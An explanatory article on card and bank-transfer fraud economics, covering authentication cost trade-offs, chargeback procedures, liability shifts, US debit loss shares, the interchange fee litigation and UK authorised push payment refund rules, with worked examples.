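Some honest customers also fail to complete the challenge because their phone is in another room, the code arrives late, or they decide the purchase isn't worth the trouble. The European fraud statistics don't include these abandoned purchases, so they leave out much of the harm authentication does to sales. Shops can count the buyers who never finish, but that number includes thieves whom the challenge stopped and honest buyers who come back later or use another card.

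Challenging every payer can lose more money than it saves if honest buyers abandon their purchases. The earlier figures were $5 for losing a good customer and $100 for approving a fraud. If 100 of 100,000 payments are fraudulent and a challenge stops 90% of fraud, challenging everyone saves $9,000. But if 10% of honest buyers give up, the lost sales cost about $50,000. Challenging everyone would save money overall only if fewer than about 1.8% of honest buyers gave up.

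Selective challenges do much better. With *p*, *L* and *m* as in the cut-off formula, let *s* be the share of fraud that the challenge stops, and *a* the share of honest buyers who abandon it. A challenge is cheaper than simple approval when

*psL* > (1 − *p*)*am*

With the same numbers, a challenge is worthwhile whenever the chance of fraud is above about 0.55%. Refusing outright becomes cheaper than a challenge only above about 31%. Without the option of a challenge, the issuer would refuse everything above 4.8%, so the extra check saves many sales. If 20% of honest buyers gave up instead of 10%, a challenge would be worthwhile only above about 1.1%. The 10% and 90% are only illustrative, and a real issuer would have to measure both.

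### The new EU regulation

The EU is replacing PSD2 with a new directive and a Payment Services Regulation, and the regulation will contain the rules on strong authentication. The law firm Freshfields explains that the regulation, unlike a directive, will apply in every member state without national legislation. *PSD3 and PSR published*, a summary by the law firm Matheson, lists uncertainty over how to apply strong authentication among the problems the new laws are meant to address.

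According to Arthur Cox's *PSD3 and PSR final compromise texts published*, the new text specifies more precisely when a provider must authenticate the payer, treats merchant-initiated payments more clearly, and adds accessibility requirements. The clarification could matter a good deal, because providers classed 26% of their unauthenticated online card payments in 2024 as outside the scope of the current rules, and the EBA and ECB doubted that all providers had applied those rules correctly. The payments classed as out of scope had a fraud rate of 0.16% to 0.18%, about twice that of payments under the risk-analysis exemption.

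The regulation was not yet law in early November 2026. Member states' ambassadors had approved the agreed package in April (Agence Europe, *EU countries approve European Parliament/EU Council agreement on payment services reform*, 2026), and the European Parliament's economic committee had approved it by early May (MLex, *Revised EU payment services rules formally approved by lawmakers*, 2026). The Council, which represents the member states, adopted its position on October 29 by 27 votes to none. The regulation still needed a second reading in Parliament, signature and publication (Berryman, *Two EU sites, two clocks*, 2026).

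According to the software company Finologee, most of the rules will apply 21 months after the regulation enters into force, which happens 20 days after publication. Even if the regulation were published in January 2027, providers would have until late 2028 to comply.

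## What does a chargeback reverse?

Some fraud gets past both the scoring model and the extra checks, and the cardholder finds it later on a statement. Suppose that on March 1 a thief uses a stolen card number to order a $200 headset from an online shop. The shop doesn't use 3-D Secure, the issuer approves the payment, and the shop ships the headset to an address the thief chose. The cardholder can get the $200 back through a chargeback, but the shop is unlikely to recover the headset.

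### A disputed headset, step by step

The cardholder reports the charge to the issuer, which usually cancels the card number and puts $200 back in the account as a provisional credit that it can withdraw if the claim turns out to be wrong. The issuer then files a dispute through the network, with a reason code that identifies the complaint for the shop. For online fraud on a Visa card, the code is 10.4. Visa's *Other Fraud* gives two common causes of these disputes: a thief used the card number, or the cardholder didn't recognise the shop's name on the statement.

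The issuer recovers the $200 from the acquirer, and the acquirer takes it from the shop. Adyen, a payment processor, usually debits the shop within days of the first notice, before anyone has considered the shop's evidence.

The shop can accept the loss or contest the chargeback. Proof that the cardholder passed a 3-D Secure check would be a strong defence, but this shop has none. It can show that a courier delivered the parcel, but delivery to a stranger's address supports the cardholder's claim.

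If the shop contests the dispute anyway, its acquirer sends the evidence to the issuer in a stage called pre-arbitration. Elavon, an acquirer, lists the time limits for Visa fraud disputes. The issuer has 120 days from the payment to open the dispute, and the acquirer has 30 days to send the evidence. The issuer then has 30 days to respond, and the acquirer has 10 more days to ask Visa for a ruling. If everyone took the full time, the dispute over the March 1 order would reach Visa on September 7.

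Mastercard also allows most cardholders 120 days, according to Chargebacks911's *Mastercard Chargeback Arbitration*. The shop and its acquirer then have 45 days to respond, though Chargebacks911's *Mastercard Chargeback Process* notes that the acquirer uses part of that time. This response, called a second presentment, moves the money back from the issuer to the acquirer, according to Mastercard's *Dispute Resolution Cycle*. The issuer has another 45 days to object, and if the acquirer accepts the objection, Adyen records a second chargeback. By then the same $200 has moved between the banks four times, counting the original payment.

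Few shops would take a $200 dispute as far as arbitration. Chargeflow, which sells dispute services to merchants, puts Visa's fee for a ruling at $600, which the losing side pays. A shop would therefore risk another $600 to recover $200, which is worthwhile only if its chance of winning is above 75%, even if preparing the case costs nothing.

Merchants pay less if they accept a dispute quickly. Since April 2025, Visa has charged nothing when a US merchant accepts a dispute within ten days, according to Chargebacks911's *Visa Rule Changes*. The fee rises to $3 by the end of the 30 days, and to $7 if the merchant never responds. Merchant Advisory Group's *Everything You Need to Know* (2025) advises merchants to identify early which disputes they are willing to accept. The headset shop has no good evidence, so it would probably accept the dispute quickly.

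### Restoration, compensation and reimbursement

Suppose the headset cost the shop $150 and the acquirer charges $20 for handling the dispute. After the chargeback, the cardholder has the full $200 back, but has lost some time and has a new card number. The issuer has recovered what it credited to the cardholder. The shop has neither the headset nor the payment, and it has paid the fee, so it is $170 worse off than if the order had never come in. The thief still has the headset, and the dispute process doesn't require anyone to look for him.

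Before the chargeback, the cardholder was down $200 and the shop was up $50, a combined loss of $150. Afterwards, the cardholder had lost nothing and the shop had lost $170. The chargeback moved the loss from the cardholder to the shop and increased the combined loss by $20.

People use "reversing a payment" for three different outcomes:

- **Restoration** puts the earlier state back exactly. If the shop had become suspicious and cancelled the order before posting the parcel, the issuer would have released the $200 and the headset would still be on the shelf.
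- **Compensation** is a later action that offsets an earlier one but leaves some difference behind. When an honest customer returns an unwanted headset for a refund, the shop has an opened box to sell and somebody has paid for the postage.
- **Reimbursement** means that another party pays the victim, while the thief may keep the money or goods. This is what the chargeback does for the cardholder in the headset case.

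Card payments therefore seem reversible largely because chargebacks shift the loss to someone else. This still helps the cardholder, who could do little to prevent the fraud, and gives the shop a reason to check its next order more carefully. But it works only if there is someone who can cover the loss.

### Who has to be there to pay

A chargeback starts only if the cardholder notices the charge and reports it in time. Florêncio and Herley (2011), in *Is Everything We Know About Password-Stealing Wrong?*, show how hard it is to drain a bank account unnoticed by taking small amounts. Suppose a thief wants to take $10,000 in a thousand transfers of $10. If *p* is the chance that the customer notices any one transfer, the chance that all of them go unnoticed is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰, which is above 50% only if *p* is below 0.07%. A thief who takes $10 from each of a thousand people has better odds,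 because one victim who notices doesn't expose the other thefts so directly.

The issuer also needs a record showing which merchant received the money and which acquirer handled the payment. Card networks create this record for every purchase. A person who loses $200 in cash has no such record and no recipient's bank to claim the money from.

The shop returns the money because it has a continuing contract with its acquirer, separate from the Visa rules that govern the banks in Visa's system. The acquirer handles the shop's future card sales, so it can deduct the $200 from the next day's takings. A shop that doesn't pay its debts may also struggle to find another acquirer. Mastercard's *Security Rules and Procedures Merchant Edition* (2025) requires acquirers to check a shared database before they accept a new merchant, and to add merchants whose contracts they end for certain reasons.

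If the shop has gone bankrupt, its acquirer has to cover the chargeback. The sums can be large when customers pay long before they receive anything, as with holidays or concert tickets. Visa reported a large increase in disputes over undelivered purchases when merchants failed during the Covid-19 pandemic. Its rules let issuers file such disputes up to 120 days after the expected delivery date, but no later than 540 days after the payment. An acquirer that processed a year of ticket sales for a festival could owe refunds on nearly all of them if the organiser went bankrupt.

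Acquirers therefore have good reason to investigate merchants before accepting them, and the networks add penalties. If an acquirer fails to correct poor screening, Mastercard can charge it up to $100,000 for each 30-day period, to a maximum of $500,000 in a year.

### Why thieves need money mules

Someone who steals a card number can use it to buy goods, such as a headset, but someone who steals a bank password has to move money out of the account by a route that the bank can't reverse.

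Florêncio and Herley, two researchers at Microsoft, argue that US banks must be able to reverse transfers that need only a password, because the banks promise to refund consumers for unauthorised transfers and keep that promise. If anyone with a password could make transfers that nobody could trace or reverse, a dishonest customer could send her own money to a secret account, say that a thief had done it, and collect a refund. Every customer would have this opportunity, and banks couldn't afford to keep paying the refunds.

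Thieves get round this with money mules, people who receive stolen money and send it on. Many mules believe they have a real job working from home. In the paper's example, a thief sends $9,000 from a victim's account to a mule, who keeps $900 as commission and wires $8,100 to the thief. The mule signs for the wire in person, so he can't deny having sent it. When the victim complains, the bank refunds her and takes the $9,000 back from the mule. The mule therefore loses $8,100, which the thief keeps.

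In this view, the thief's real victim is the mule. The thief uses the stolen password only to make the job look genuine and to supply money for long enough that the mule agrees to send it on. The headset shop was in a similar position, because it received a payment the issuer could reverse and handed over goods it couldn't recover.

If each theft needs a mule, the supply of mules limits the number of thefts. Researchers who took over Torpig, a network of infected computers, found 8,310 banking passwords in ten days, a rate of about 300,000 a year. The journalist Brian Krebs, who had interviewed more than 150 mules, reported that most handled only one transfer. Using every password from that one network would have taken about 300,000 mules a year. Florêncio and Herley infer that thieves never make money from most stolen passwords, and they question whether making passwords harder to steal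 would reduce losses much.

Their evidence from black-market prices is weaker. They cite credentials on sale for $500 that gave access to accounts holding $10 million, and reason that nobody would sell so cheaply if emptying the accounts were easy. But they point out that no published study had observed a completed sale and that many sellers cheat. The low prices could therefore mean buyers expect the credentials to be fake.

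The claim that mules bear the loss also holds only if they have money, and Florêncio and Herley think mules are mostly poor. If the mule in the example has only his $900 commission, the bank recovers that and loses the other $8,100, unless it can collect the debt later. Thieves may therefore take more from banks, and less from mules, than the paper's main example suggests.

The argument covers only US consumers and dates from 2011. It is weaker for payment systems that let a victim send money the bank can't call back. A thief may not need a mule to make those payments final, though he may still want one to hide where the money went.

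### Customers who dispute genuine purchases

A chargeback can also create a loss where there was no theft. A buyer who has received the headset can tell the issuer that a stranger ordered it. If the issuer believes this, the buyer keeps the headset and gets the $200 back. The industry calls this friendly fraud or first-party misuse. Some of these customers are lying, while others have forgotten the purchase or don't know that a relative used the card.

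Florêncio and Herley's dishonest bank customer was trying the same trick, but a card issuer has less reason to guard against it. An issuer that accepts a false dispute can often recover the refund from the shop, while a bank that refunds a transfer it can't reverse loses its own money. Visa now charges US issuers $5 for each excess dispute when their dispute rate is more than 150% of the regional average, according to Chargebacks911's *Visa Chargeback Rules*. The fee gives issuers some reason to question doubtful claims, but it is small compared with the price of a headset.

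Since April 2023, Visa's rules have also given merchants a remedy for disputed online purchases, based on merchants and issuers sharing data to identify trusted customers. The fraud claim looks much less convincing if the headset was ordered from the same phone and sent to the same address as earlier purchases that the customer never disputed.

Nobody has a reliable count of false disputes, because payment records don't show whether a customer is lying. Seamless Chex, a payments vendor, says Visa estimates that friendly fraud makes up roughly 75% of disputes. That figure is not good evidence, because Seamless Chex sells protection against disputes and gains from a high number, and it also misreports Visa's 2026 limits for merchants.

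Visa also has a commercial interest. In April 2026, while announcing six new or improved dispute tools, Visa (2026) reported that it had processed 106 million disputes in 2025, 35% more than in 2019. The count is probably sound, since it comes from the network's own records. But Visa didn't say how much the number of payments had grown over that period, so the increase doesn't show that payments had become more likely to be disputed. Chargeflow puts Visa's volume at 281.3 billion payments in the 2026 fiscal year. Together, the two figures imply about four disputes per 10,000 payments, although the periods don't quite match.

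### How the networks police disputes

Visa and Mastercard monitor merchants whose disputes are far above that average. Visa's current programme began in 2025. Each month, according to Visa (2025), it calculates this ratio for online and phone payments:

(fraud reports + disputes) ÷ settled payments

A fraudulent payment can count twice toward a merchant's ratio, because the issuer may both report the fraud and file a dispute. If a shop takes 100,000 online Visa payments in a month, and issuers report and dispute 750 of them, the reports and disputes total 1,500 and the shop's ratio is 1.5%, or 150 basis points. That has been Visa's limit for merchants in the United States, Canada, the EU and Asia-Pacific since April 2026. The limit there was previously 220 basis points.

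Mastercard calculates a merchant's chargeback ratio by dividing its chargebacks in one month by its sales in the previous month, according to PayPal's *Excessive Chargeback Program*. Redo's *The Mastercard excessive chargeback program flags you at 100 chargebacks* says that a merchant enters the programme only if it exceeds both a set ratio and a minimum number of chargebacks.

| Who is over the limit | Monthly ratio, in basis points | Minimum monthly count |
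|---|---|---|
| Visa acquirer, "above standard" | 50 | 1,500 |
| Visa acquirer, "excessive" | 70 | 1,500 |
| Visa merchant, "excessive" | 150 | 1,500 |
| Mastercard merchant, "excessive" | 150 | 100 |
| Mastercard merchant, "high excessive" | 300 | 300 |

These ratios count payments, while most of the fraud rates given earlier measure money, so the two kinds of basis points aren't comparable.

*Update to the Visa Acquirer Monitoring Program (VAMP)*, a notice from the processor Checkout.com, lists the fee for an excessive merchant as $8 for each fraud report or dispute, after a grace period for a first breach. The shop with 750 frauds would owe $12,000 a month. Acquirers have a much lower limit than merchants, so an acquirer may want to drop a merchant at 100 basis points even though the merchant is within its own limit.

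Mastercard will move its existing monitoring into a new programme in April 2027, according to ChargebackHelp's *Mastercard GMAP Compliance for Merchant Portfolios*. Justt's *Mastercard GMAP* reports that the 150-point limit will fall in stages from 2029 and reach 90 in 2031. Mastercard's harsher programme for suspected scam merchants started in July 2026. Chargeflow describes the penalty as immediate termination, with no time to improve.

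A merchant can also lower its Visa ratio without preventing any fraud. PayPal's *The evolution of dispute management* describes a service that automatically refunds certain claims before they become formal disputes, and Visa leaves those claims out of its dispute count. The issuer's fraud report may still count, but the dispute isn't counted as well. A merchant close to its limit may therefore refund a small claim it believes is false.

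## Who ends up paying for card fraud?

The shop that sold the $200 headset took the loss because it hadn't used 3-D Secure. If the thief had used the card differently, the issuer or even the cardholder might have paid instead. The law limits what a cardholder can owe, and network rules divide most of the rest between issuers and merchants. Issuers and merchants then recover some of their losses through fees and prices, so customers who had nothing to do with the fraud pay part of the cost.

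### What a cardholder can owe

In the United States, the Truth in Lending Act limits a credit cardholder's liability for unauthorised use to $50. If the thief has only the card number, as in most online fraud, the cardholder owes nothing.

For debit cards, the Electronic Fund Transfer Act makes the customer's liability depend on how fast she reports the problem. Suppose a customer notices on Monday that her card is missing, and a thief spends $40 with it on Tuesday and $300 on Friday.

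- If she tells her bank by the end of Wednesday, two business days after noticing, she can owe at most $50. Here she would owe $40, and the bank could block the card before Friday.
- If she waits until the following Monday, the limit is $500. She could owe the full $340, provided the bank can show that an earlier report would have prevented the Friday purchase.
- If a statement shows the thefts and she doesn't report them within 60 days of the bank sending it, her liability for later thefts that a report would have prevented has no limit.

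If she still has the card and the thief has only the number, she owes nothing as long as she reports the fraud within those 60 days.

In the EU, PSD2 limits the payer's liability to €50 when someone uses a lost or stolen card. The payer owes nothing if they couldn't have noticed the loss or theft before the payment, or if the issuer didn't require strong customer authentication. A payer who commits fraud bears the whole loss. A payer who is grossly negligent, for example by keeping a written PIN next to the card, generally does too, unless the issuer didn't require strong authentication.

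Visa and Mastercard go further than US law with "zero liability" policies, under which the cardholder pays nothing for unauthorised purchases. Both expect the customer to take care of the card and report fraud promptly, and both exclude some business cards and prepaid cards that aren't registered to a named person. Visa's policy also excludes payments carried by other networks. Many US debit cards work on a second network, and the customer may not know which one carried a purchase.

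All these protections cover payments that the customer didn't authorise. Different rules apply when a criminal deceives customers into sending the money themselves.

### When the loss moves between issuer and shop

A liability shift is a rule that moves a fraud loss from one party to another depending on which security measure was used. The largest in the United States took effect in October 2015 and covered counterfeit cards. A magnetic stripe holds fixed data that a thief can copy onto a blank card, while a chip produces a new code for each payment, so a working copy is very hard to make. The chip's protection depends on the card having a chip and the shop being able to read it.

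Before the liability shift, the issuer usually bore the loss when someone paid in person with a counterfeit card, so shops had little reason to buy chip readers. Issuers had little reason to pay for chip cards that few shops could read. Since the shift, the loss has fallen on whichever side lacks chip equipment. If a thief copies the stripe of a chip card and swipes the copy at a shop without a chip reader, the shop's acquirer bears the loss and normally passes it on to the shop. If the shop has a reader but the issuer never put a chip on the card, the issuer pays. The issuer also pays if both sides have the equipment or neither does.

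The other main shift applies to online payments, where passing a 3-D Secure check normally moves the loss from the shop to the issuer.

The same $200 fraud can therefore fall on any of the three parties:

| How the thief spends the $200 | Who bears the loss |
|---|---|
| Enters a stolen credit card number on a shop's website, without a 3-D Secure check | Shop |
| Places the same order and passes the 3-D Secure check | Issuer |
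| Swipes a copy of a chip card at a shop with no chip reader | Shop |
| Swipes a copy of a card that has no chip, at a shop with a chip reader | Issuer |
| Uses a stolen debit card at a shop with a chip reader, and the owner reports it within two business days | Issuer, though the owner may owe up to $50 if no zero-liability policy applies |
| Uses the same card a week after the owner noticed it was missing but didn't report it | Owner, if no zero-liability policy applies |
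| Spends a stolen gift card | Whoever held the gift card |

### How US debit losses are divided

The best public figures on who bears the losses come from the Federal Reserve Board's survey of large debit card issuers. In 2023, merchants absorbed 49.9% of fraud losses, issuers 28.3% and cardholders 21.8%. In 2011, issuers had absorbed most of them. Applying these shares to the total fraud rates gives each party's loss relative to spending:

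| Who bore the loss | Share in 2011 | Basis points in 2011 | Share in 2023 | Basis points in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merchants | 38.3% | 3.0 | 49.9% | 8.8 |
| Issuers | 59.8% | 4.7 | 28.3% | 5.0 |
| Cardholders | Under 1.8% | 0.1 | 21.8% | 3.8 |

The issuers' share of fraud losses halved, even though their losses per dollar of spending rose slightly. The merchants' loss rate nearly tripled, and the cardholders' rate rose from almost nothing to nearly 4 basis points. The Board attributes much of the increase in the merchants' share to the growth of online shopping, where merchants bear 65.1% of the losses.

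The Board's merchant figures are estimates that assume acquirers pass every fraud chargeback on to the merchant. They therefore overstate merchants' losses when a merchant goes bankrupt and the acquirer has to pay. The figures also leave out what merchants spend on preventing fraud and the sales they lose by refusing good customers.

The division varies a great deal by type of card and network. These are the losses in 2023, in basis points:

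| Type of payment | Merchants | Issuers | Cardholders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debit, dual-message networks | 11.3 | 3.7 | 2.5 |
| Debit, single-message networks | 2.2 | 3.0 | 1.4 |
| Prepaid cards | 4.6 | 132.1 | 175.9 |

Hayashi's figures for the Kansas City Fed separate in-person from online payments made with non-prepaid debit cards. On dual-message networks, the in-person fraud rate fell between 2021 and 2023. Merchants' losses fell by 1.0 basis point and issuers' by 0.2, but cardholders' losses rose by 0.8. Online, merchants' losses rose by 1.1 basis points and cardholders' by 0.3, while issuers' fell by 0.1.

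On single-message networks, losses rose for all three parties. For in-person purchases, issuers bore most of the increase, with their losses rising by 1.0 basis point. Online, merchants' loss rate rose from 5.4 to 12.8 basis points, but this has little effect on the national total because these networks carried only about 5% of online debit spending in 2023.

### Why do cardholders bear a fifth of the losses?

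A cardholder share of 21.8% is hard to reconcile with the promise of zero liability. Prepaid cards explain part of that share. The Board's rates imply that these cards made up about 1% of spending in the fraud data but more than 40% of cardholders' losses. Without them, cardholders' share would be about 15%. Someone who loses an unregistered prepaid card may have no claim under a zero-liability policy and no easy way to prove that the balance was theirs.

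Cardholders lost about 2.2 basis points on ordinary debit cards. Federal law allows banks to charge customers something when a card is lost or stolen. The average fraudulent payment was $78, so a 21.8% share comes to about $17 per payment, well below the $50 limit.

But cardholders also bore 30.7% of losses from counterfeit cards and about 13% of the online fraud losses that issuers could divide between the parties. In these cases customers usually still have the real card, and they owe nothing if they report the fraud in time.

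Some of these customers may have reported too late, and others may have had business accounts, which the consumer law doesn't cover. Some issuers may also record losses inconsistently. The published tables don't separate business accounts from personal ones, or show how many customers reported late and how many asked for a refund and didn't get one. The tables show that "zero liability" is a poor description of what happens to debit card holders as a group, but without those details they don't show that banks are breaking their promises.

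A change in the mix of payments can't be the whole explanation either, because the cardholders' share rose for every type of fraud and every category of card, according to the Board. Hayashi doesn't explain the increase, but cites research that found financially vulnerable people are more likely to experience fraud and to bear the loss. She suggests finding out which customers lose money on debit cards. If they are mostly people with little savings, the losses cause much more hardship than one would expect from an average of a few cents per $100.

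### How fees and prices cover the losses

The party that first bears a fraud loss can often pass it on. Issuers do this through interchange fees. The US cap on large banks' debit interchange fees includes 5 basis points to cover fraud losses, and these issuers lost an average of 4.96 basis points to fraud in 2023.

The Merchants Payments Coalition's *Visa, Mastercard Push Fraud Costs Onto Merchants* argues that merchants therefore pay for fraud twice, once in advance through the fee and again through chargebacks. The coalition lobbies for lower card fees, and "twice" is misleading, because the fee covers losses that issuers absorb and chargebacks cover different ones. But the coalition is right that most fraud costs fall on merchants. They lose about 8.8 basis points directly and pay up to 5 more through the fee, together nearly 80% of all fraud losses on these cards. Cardholders bear almost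 all the rest.

Banks earn a comfortable margin on capped debit payments. The average fee was 23 cents, about 80% more than issuers' costs, which the Board puts at 12.7 cents per payment including fraud losses, fraud prevention and customer inquiries. The coalition's claim that banks make a 500% profit on debit fees compares an average fee of 24 cents with costs of 4.1 cents, which cover only authorization, clearing and settlement.

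A bank that receives a fixed fee still has a reason to fight fraud, because it keeps whatever it saves. On $1 billion of debit purchases, the 5 basis points bring in up to $500,000. A quarter of large issuers lose less than 2.81 basis points to fraud, or $281,000, so they have at least $219,000 left over at the full fee. Another quarter lose more than 6.67 basis points, or $667,000, and have to cover at least $167,000 from other income.

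Merchants recover their fraud losses mainly through prices. On an $80 purchase, they lose an average of 7 cents directly, and the part of the fee that covers fraud is 4 cents. If a shop adds those 11 cents to its prices, customers who pay in cash also help cover card fraud. How much shops pass on is disputed. The American Bankers Association, which has as much at stake as the merchants do, maintains that merchants kept the savings when debit fees fell and that customers got higher bank fees and fewer free accounts (ABA Banking Journal, *ABA files amicus brief urging Eighth Circuit to reverse vacatur*, 2026).

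Acquirers protect themselves with reserves. An acquirer that doubts a merchant might hold back 10% of the merchant's card sales for six months. A shop with $50,000 of card sales a month would then have $30,000 held back, which the acquirer could use to pay chargebacks if the shop failed.

A merchant can also buy a guarantee from a company that screens each order, charges a fee for those it approves, and refunds the merchant if an approved order leads to a fraud chargeback. This works much like insurance. It is affordable because fraud losses are small and mostly unrelated, so fees from thousands of good orders can cover losses on the few fraudulent ones.

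A guarantor has reason to refuse more orders than the merchant would. A guarantor that charges 0.5% on a $200 order gains $1 if the order is genuine and loses $199 if it is fraudulent, so it should refuse any order with more than a 0.5% chance of fraud. If the goods cost the shop $150 and it bore the risk itself, it would gain $50 or lose $150, so it would accept a risk of up to 25%. A merchant that buys a guarantee therefore needs to watch how many orders the guarantor refuses, as well as the fee.

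### The court case over the debit fee

The fraud part of the US debit fee may not survive. On October 26, 2026, the Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled unanimously that the Federal Reserve Board must rewrite the cap on the fee, according to KFGO's *Appeals court upholds ruling in favor of North Dakota truck stop* (2026). The existing cap stayed in place because the ruling doesn't take effect until the Board has had a chance to appeal. In late October, the Board hadn't said whether it would.

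The case depends on which costs the fee may cover. In 2010, Congress told the Board to keep debit fees "reasonable and proportional" to the issuer's costs. The Board had to consider the incremental cost of authorizing, clearing and settling a payment, and leave out costs that aren't specific to a particular payment. Fraud losses don't fit neatly into either category, because a fraud loss comes from a particular payment but isn't a cost of processing it.

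The Board treated such costs as a third category that it could include. The district court held in August 2025 that the Board had no authority to do so, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *ND district court invalidates longstanding debit card interchange rule* (2025). The bankers' association replies that Congress meant the fee to cover every cost arising from an individual payment.

Another appeals court had accepted the Board's reading in 2014, when courts still deferred to an agency's reasonable interpretation of an unclear law. A third, the Sixth Circuit, had not decided a similar case as of early November 2026, according to ABA Banking Journal. If the appeals courts disagree, the Supreme Court is more likely to take up the question. The Board had also proposed cutting the 21-cent part of the cap to 14.4 cents, and that proposal was still pending when the district court ruled (ABA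 Banking Journal, 2025).

A new rule that excluded fraud losses wouldn't change who bears the loss on any particular purchase, so an issuer that has to refund a customer today would still have to do so. But large issuers could no longer rely on merchants to cover about 5 basis points of fraud, and would have to make up the money through profits, account fees or lower losses.

### Did the chip shift reduce fraud?

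The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that a loss should fall on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that can prevent it at the lowest cost. The chip-card shift followed this idea closely. Either side could delay the switch to chips, so the networks charged counterfeit losses to the side that hadn't upgraded. If the incentive worked, both sides should have bought the equipment and counterfeit fraud should have fallen.

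The results on US debit cards were disappointing. Hayashi found that between 2015 and 2021 the counterfeit fraud rate fell on single-message networks but not on dual-message networks, which carried more than half of in-person debit spending in 2023. Between 2021 and 2023, the rate fell by 0.9 basis points to 8.0 on dual-message networks and rose by 0.5 basis points to 2.2 on single-message networks.

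One possible reason for the delay is that Visa and Mastercard gave fuel stations until April 2021 to upgrade their pumps, which are expensive to replace. In the meantime, thieves could use copied cards at the old pumps, where no cashier was watching. The timing fits, but the Board's data don't separate fuel pumps from other merchants, and the decline was small.

In 2023, merchants bore about 57% of counterfeit losses on dual-message debit cards, counting only the losses that issuers could divide between the parties. Under the rules, a merchant should bear such a loss only if it lacked chip equipment. This suggests that much of the remaining fraud happened where a thief could still pay with the magnetic stripe, eight years after the liability shift.

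Some of those merchants may have made a sensible choice. A shop that loses $100 a year to counterfeit cards has no financial reason to spend $400 a year on new equipment. This outcome is consistent with the incentive argument, because the goal is to minimise the combined cost of fraud and prevention, and some fraud costs more to prevent than it causes in losses. The calculation changes if thieves move from upgraded shops to the remaining ones and raise such a shop's losses from $100 to $1,000 a year.

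Thieves can also switch methods. A chip doesn't stop someone who steals the card itself, especially where the shop doesn't ask for a PIN, and losses from lost and stolen cards rose on both types of network. Online fraud rates rose too. The Board says fraud moved online once chips made in-person payments safer, but online fraud on debit cards was already rising before 2015, so the shift to chips can't explain all of the increase.

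The evidence supports the claim that moving the loss encouraged some upgrades but didn't bring in-person fraud anywhere near European levels. It doesn't prove that the shift failed, because counterfeit fraud might have risen much further without it, and no similar group of US merchants stayed under the old rules for comparison.

Charging the whole loss to one party also weakens the other's reason to prevent it. The shop knows the delivery address and what was ordered, while the issuer knows how the customer usually spends, so either may spot fraud the other would miss. Issuers' average share of losses in 2023 was 28.3%. If an issuer bore only that share of each loss, the 4.8% cut-off in the earlier example would rise to about 15%.

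## What happens when a tricked payer sends money instantly?

A thief who tricks an account holder into sending money doesn't have to get past the issuer's checks, as a thief with a stolen card number does, because the real customer is making the payment. Criminals took £576.4 million from UK accounts through this kind of fraud, called authorised push payment fraud, in 2025, 19% more than in 2024, according to the *Annual Fraud Report 2026* from UK Finance, the banks' trade association. Criminals who broke into people's online, phone or mobile banking in the same year took £104.4 million, the lowest total since 2014.

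About 80% of the money that deceived payers lost went through Faster Payments, a UK bank transfer system. A Faster Payment reaches the recipient in seconds, without the days a card purchase allows for cancelling, and the sending bank can't simply call it back. The recipient usually isn't a card merchant, so no acquirer can deduct the loss from future sales. The receiving bank can only freeze whatever is still in the account.

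The payer's legal position is also weaker. The usual right to a refund covers payments the customer didn't authorise, but she authorised this one. Her consent therefore rules out that refund, just as it let the payment pass the authentication check.

The EBA reports that European losses from fraudulent bank transfers rose by 16% to €2.2 billion in 2024, and that customers bore about 85% of them, mainly because scams tricked them into paying. By comparison, holders of large US banks' debit cards bore about a fifth of the fraud losses on those cards. In the UK, the average case of authorised push payment fraud in 2025 cost about £2,300, compared with £132 for online or phone card fraud.

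### A "safe account" scam

Suppose a man phones Anna at 2 p.m. and says he works in her bank's fraud department. He tells her that a thief is emptying her account and that she must move her £6,000 to a "safe account" at another bank.

Anna's banking app compares the name she enters with the name on the receiving account. This check, called Confirmation of Payee in the UK, warns her if the names don't match. The account belongs to a money mule, a student who rents it out to criminals. The caller can get the names to match by telling Anna that the student is her "case officer", or he can tell her that the warning is a known fault and she should ignore it.

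Anna approves the payment with her fingerprint, and the £6,000 arrives within seconds. By 2.10 p.m. the criminals have moved most of it to two more mule accounts, and from there to a cryptocurrency exchange. At 4 p.m. Anna becomes suspicious and phones the number on the back of her card. Her bank alerts the student's bank, which freezes the £960 still in his account.

That £960 is 16% of what she sent. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026) reports that 16% was the average recovery by value on refundable claims, and that sending banks recovered nothing in 72% of those claims. The UK's Payment Systems Regulator commissioned the evaluation to test the effects of its refund rules.

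Payee-name checks are more useful when a criminal sends a false invoice with new bank details, because the victim expects to pay a particular builder or solicitor and a different name on the account is a strong warning. They are less useful in purchase scams, in which the victim pays for goods that never arrive. These made up 71% of UK cases in 2025. Someone buying concert tickets from a stranger has no particular name to expect, and the name on the account may match the one the seller gave. UK cases kept rising after large banks began introducing the check in 2020, even though it soon covered about 90% of transfers.

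Scams like Anna's, in which criminals impersonate the police, a bank or someone else, fell by 16% in the first half of 2025, and losses from them fell by 14%. UK Finance (2025) attributes these falls partly to education campaigns.

### The UK refund rules

Before October 2024, whether Anna got her money back depended largely on her bank. Many large banks had signed a voluntary refund code, and in 2023 they refunded 68% of what their customers lost. Firms outside the code, excluding one bank with its own refund guarantee, refunded 17%.

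Since October 7, 2024, the sending bank has had to refund eligible victims, normally within five business days, and the receiving bank must cover half of the refund. The rules protect individuals, very small businesses and charities that pay by Faster Payments or CHAPS, a system for large same-day transfers. The bank can deduct up to £100 from each claim and doesn't have to refund more than £85,000.

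If the student's bank returns the £960 it froze, the two banks share that as well, as a clarification from the Payment Systems Regulator explains. Assuming Anna's bank deducts the full £100, the result is:

| Party | Final gain or loss |
|---|---|
| Anna | −£100 |
| Anna's bank | −£2,470 |
| The student's bank | −£2,470 |
| The criminals | +£5,040 |

Anna's refund is almost entirely reimbursement. The only money that anyone took back from the criminals is the £960.

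The rules split the cost between Anna's bank and the first bank to receive her money, so the banks that held the later mule accounts pay nothing. Banks told Frontier Economics about fewer new measures against onward transfers than against the first payment, as one would expect if they aren't liable for those transfers.

A bank can refuse a claim if the customer was grossly negligent, for example by ignoring a clear and specific warning without good reason. It can't use this exception, or deduct the £100, if the customer was vulnerable in a way that affected her ability to protect herself. The rules also exclude false claims, ordinary disputes with a seller, payments abroad, payments to cryptocurrency exchanges and, generally, transfers between a customer's own accounts. If the caller had persuaded Anna to send the £6,000 to an exchange first, she might have had no right to a refund.

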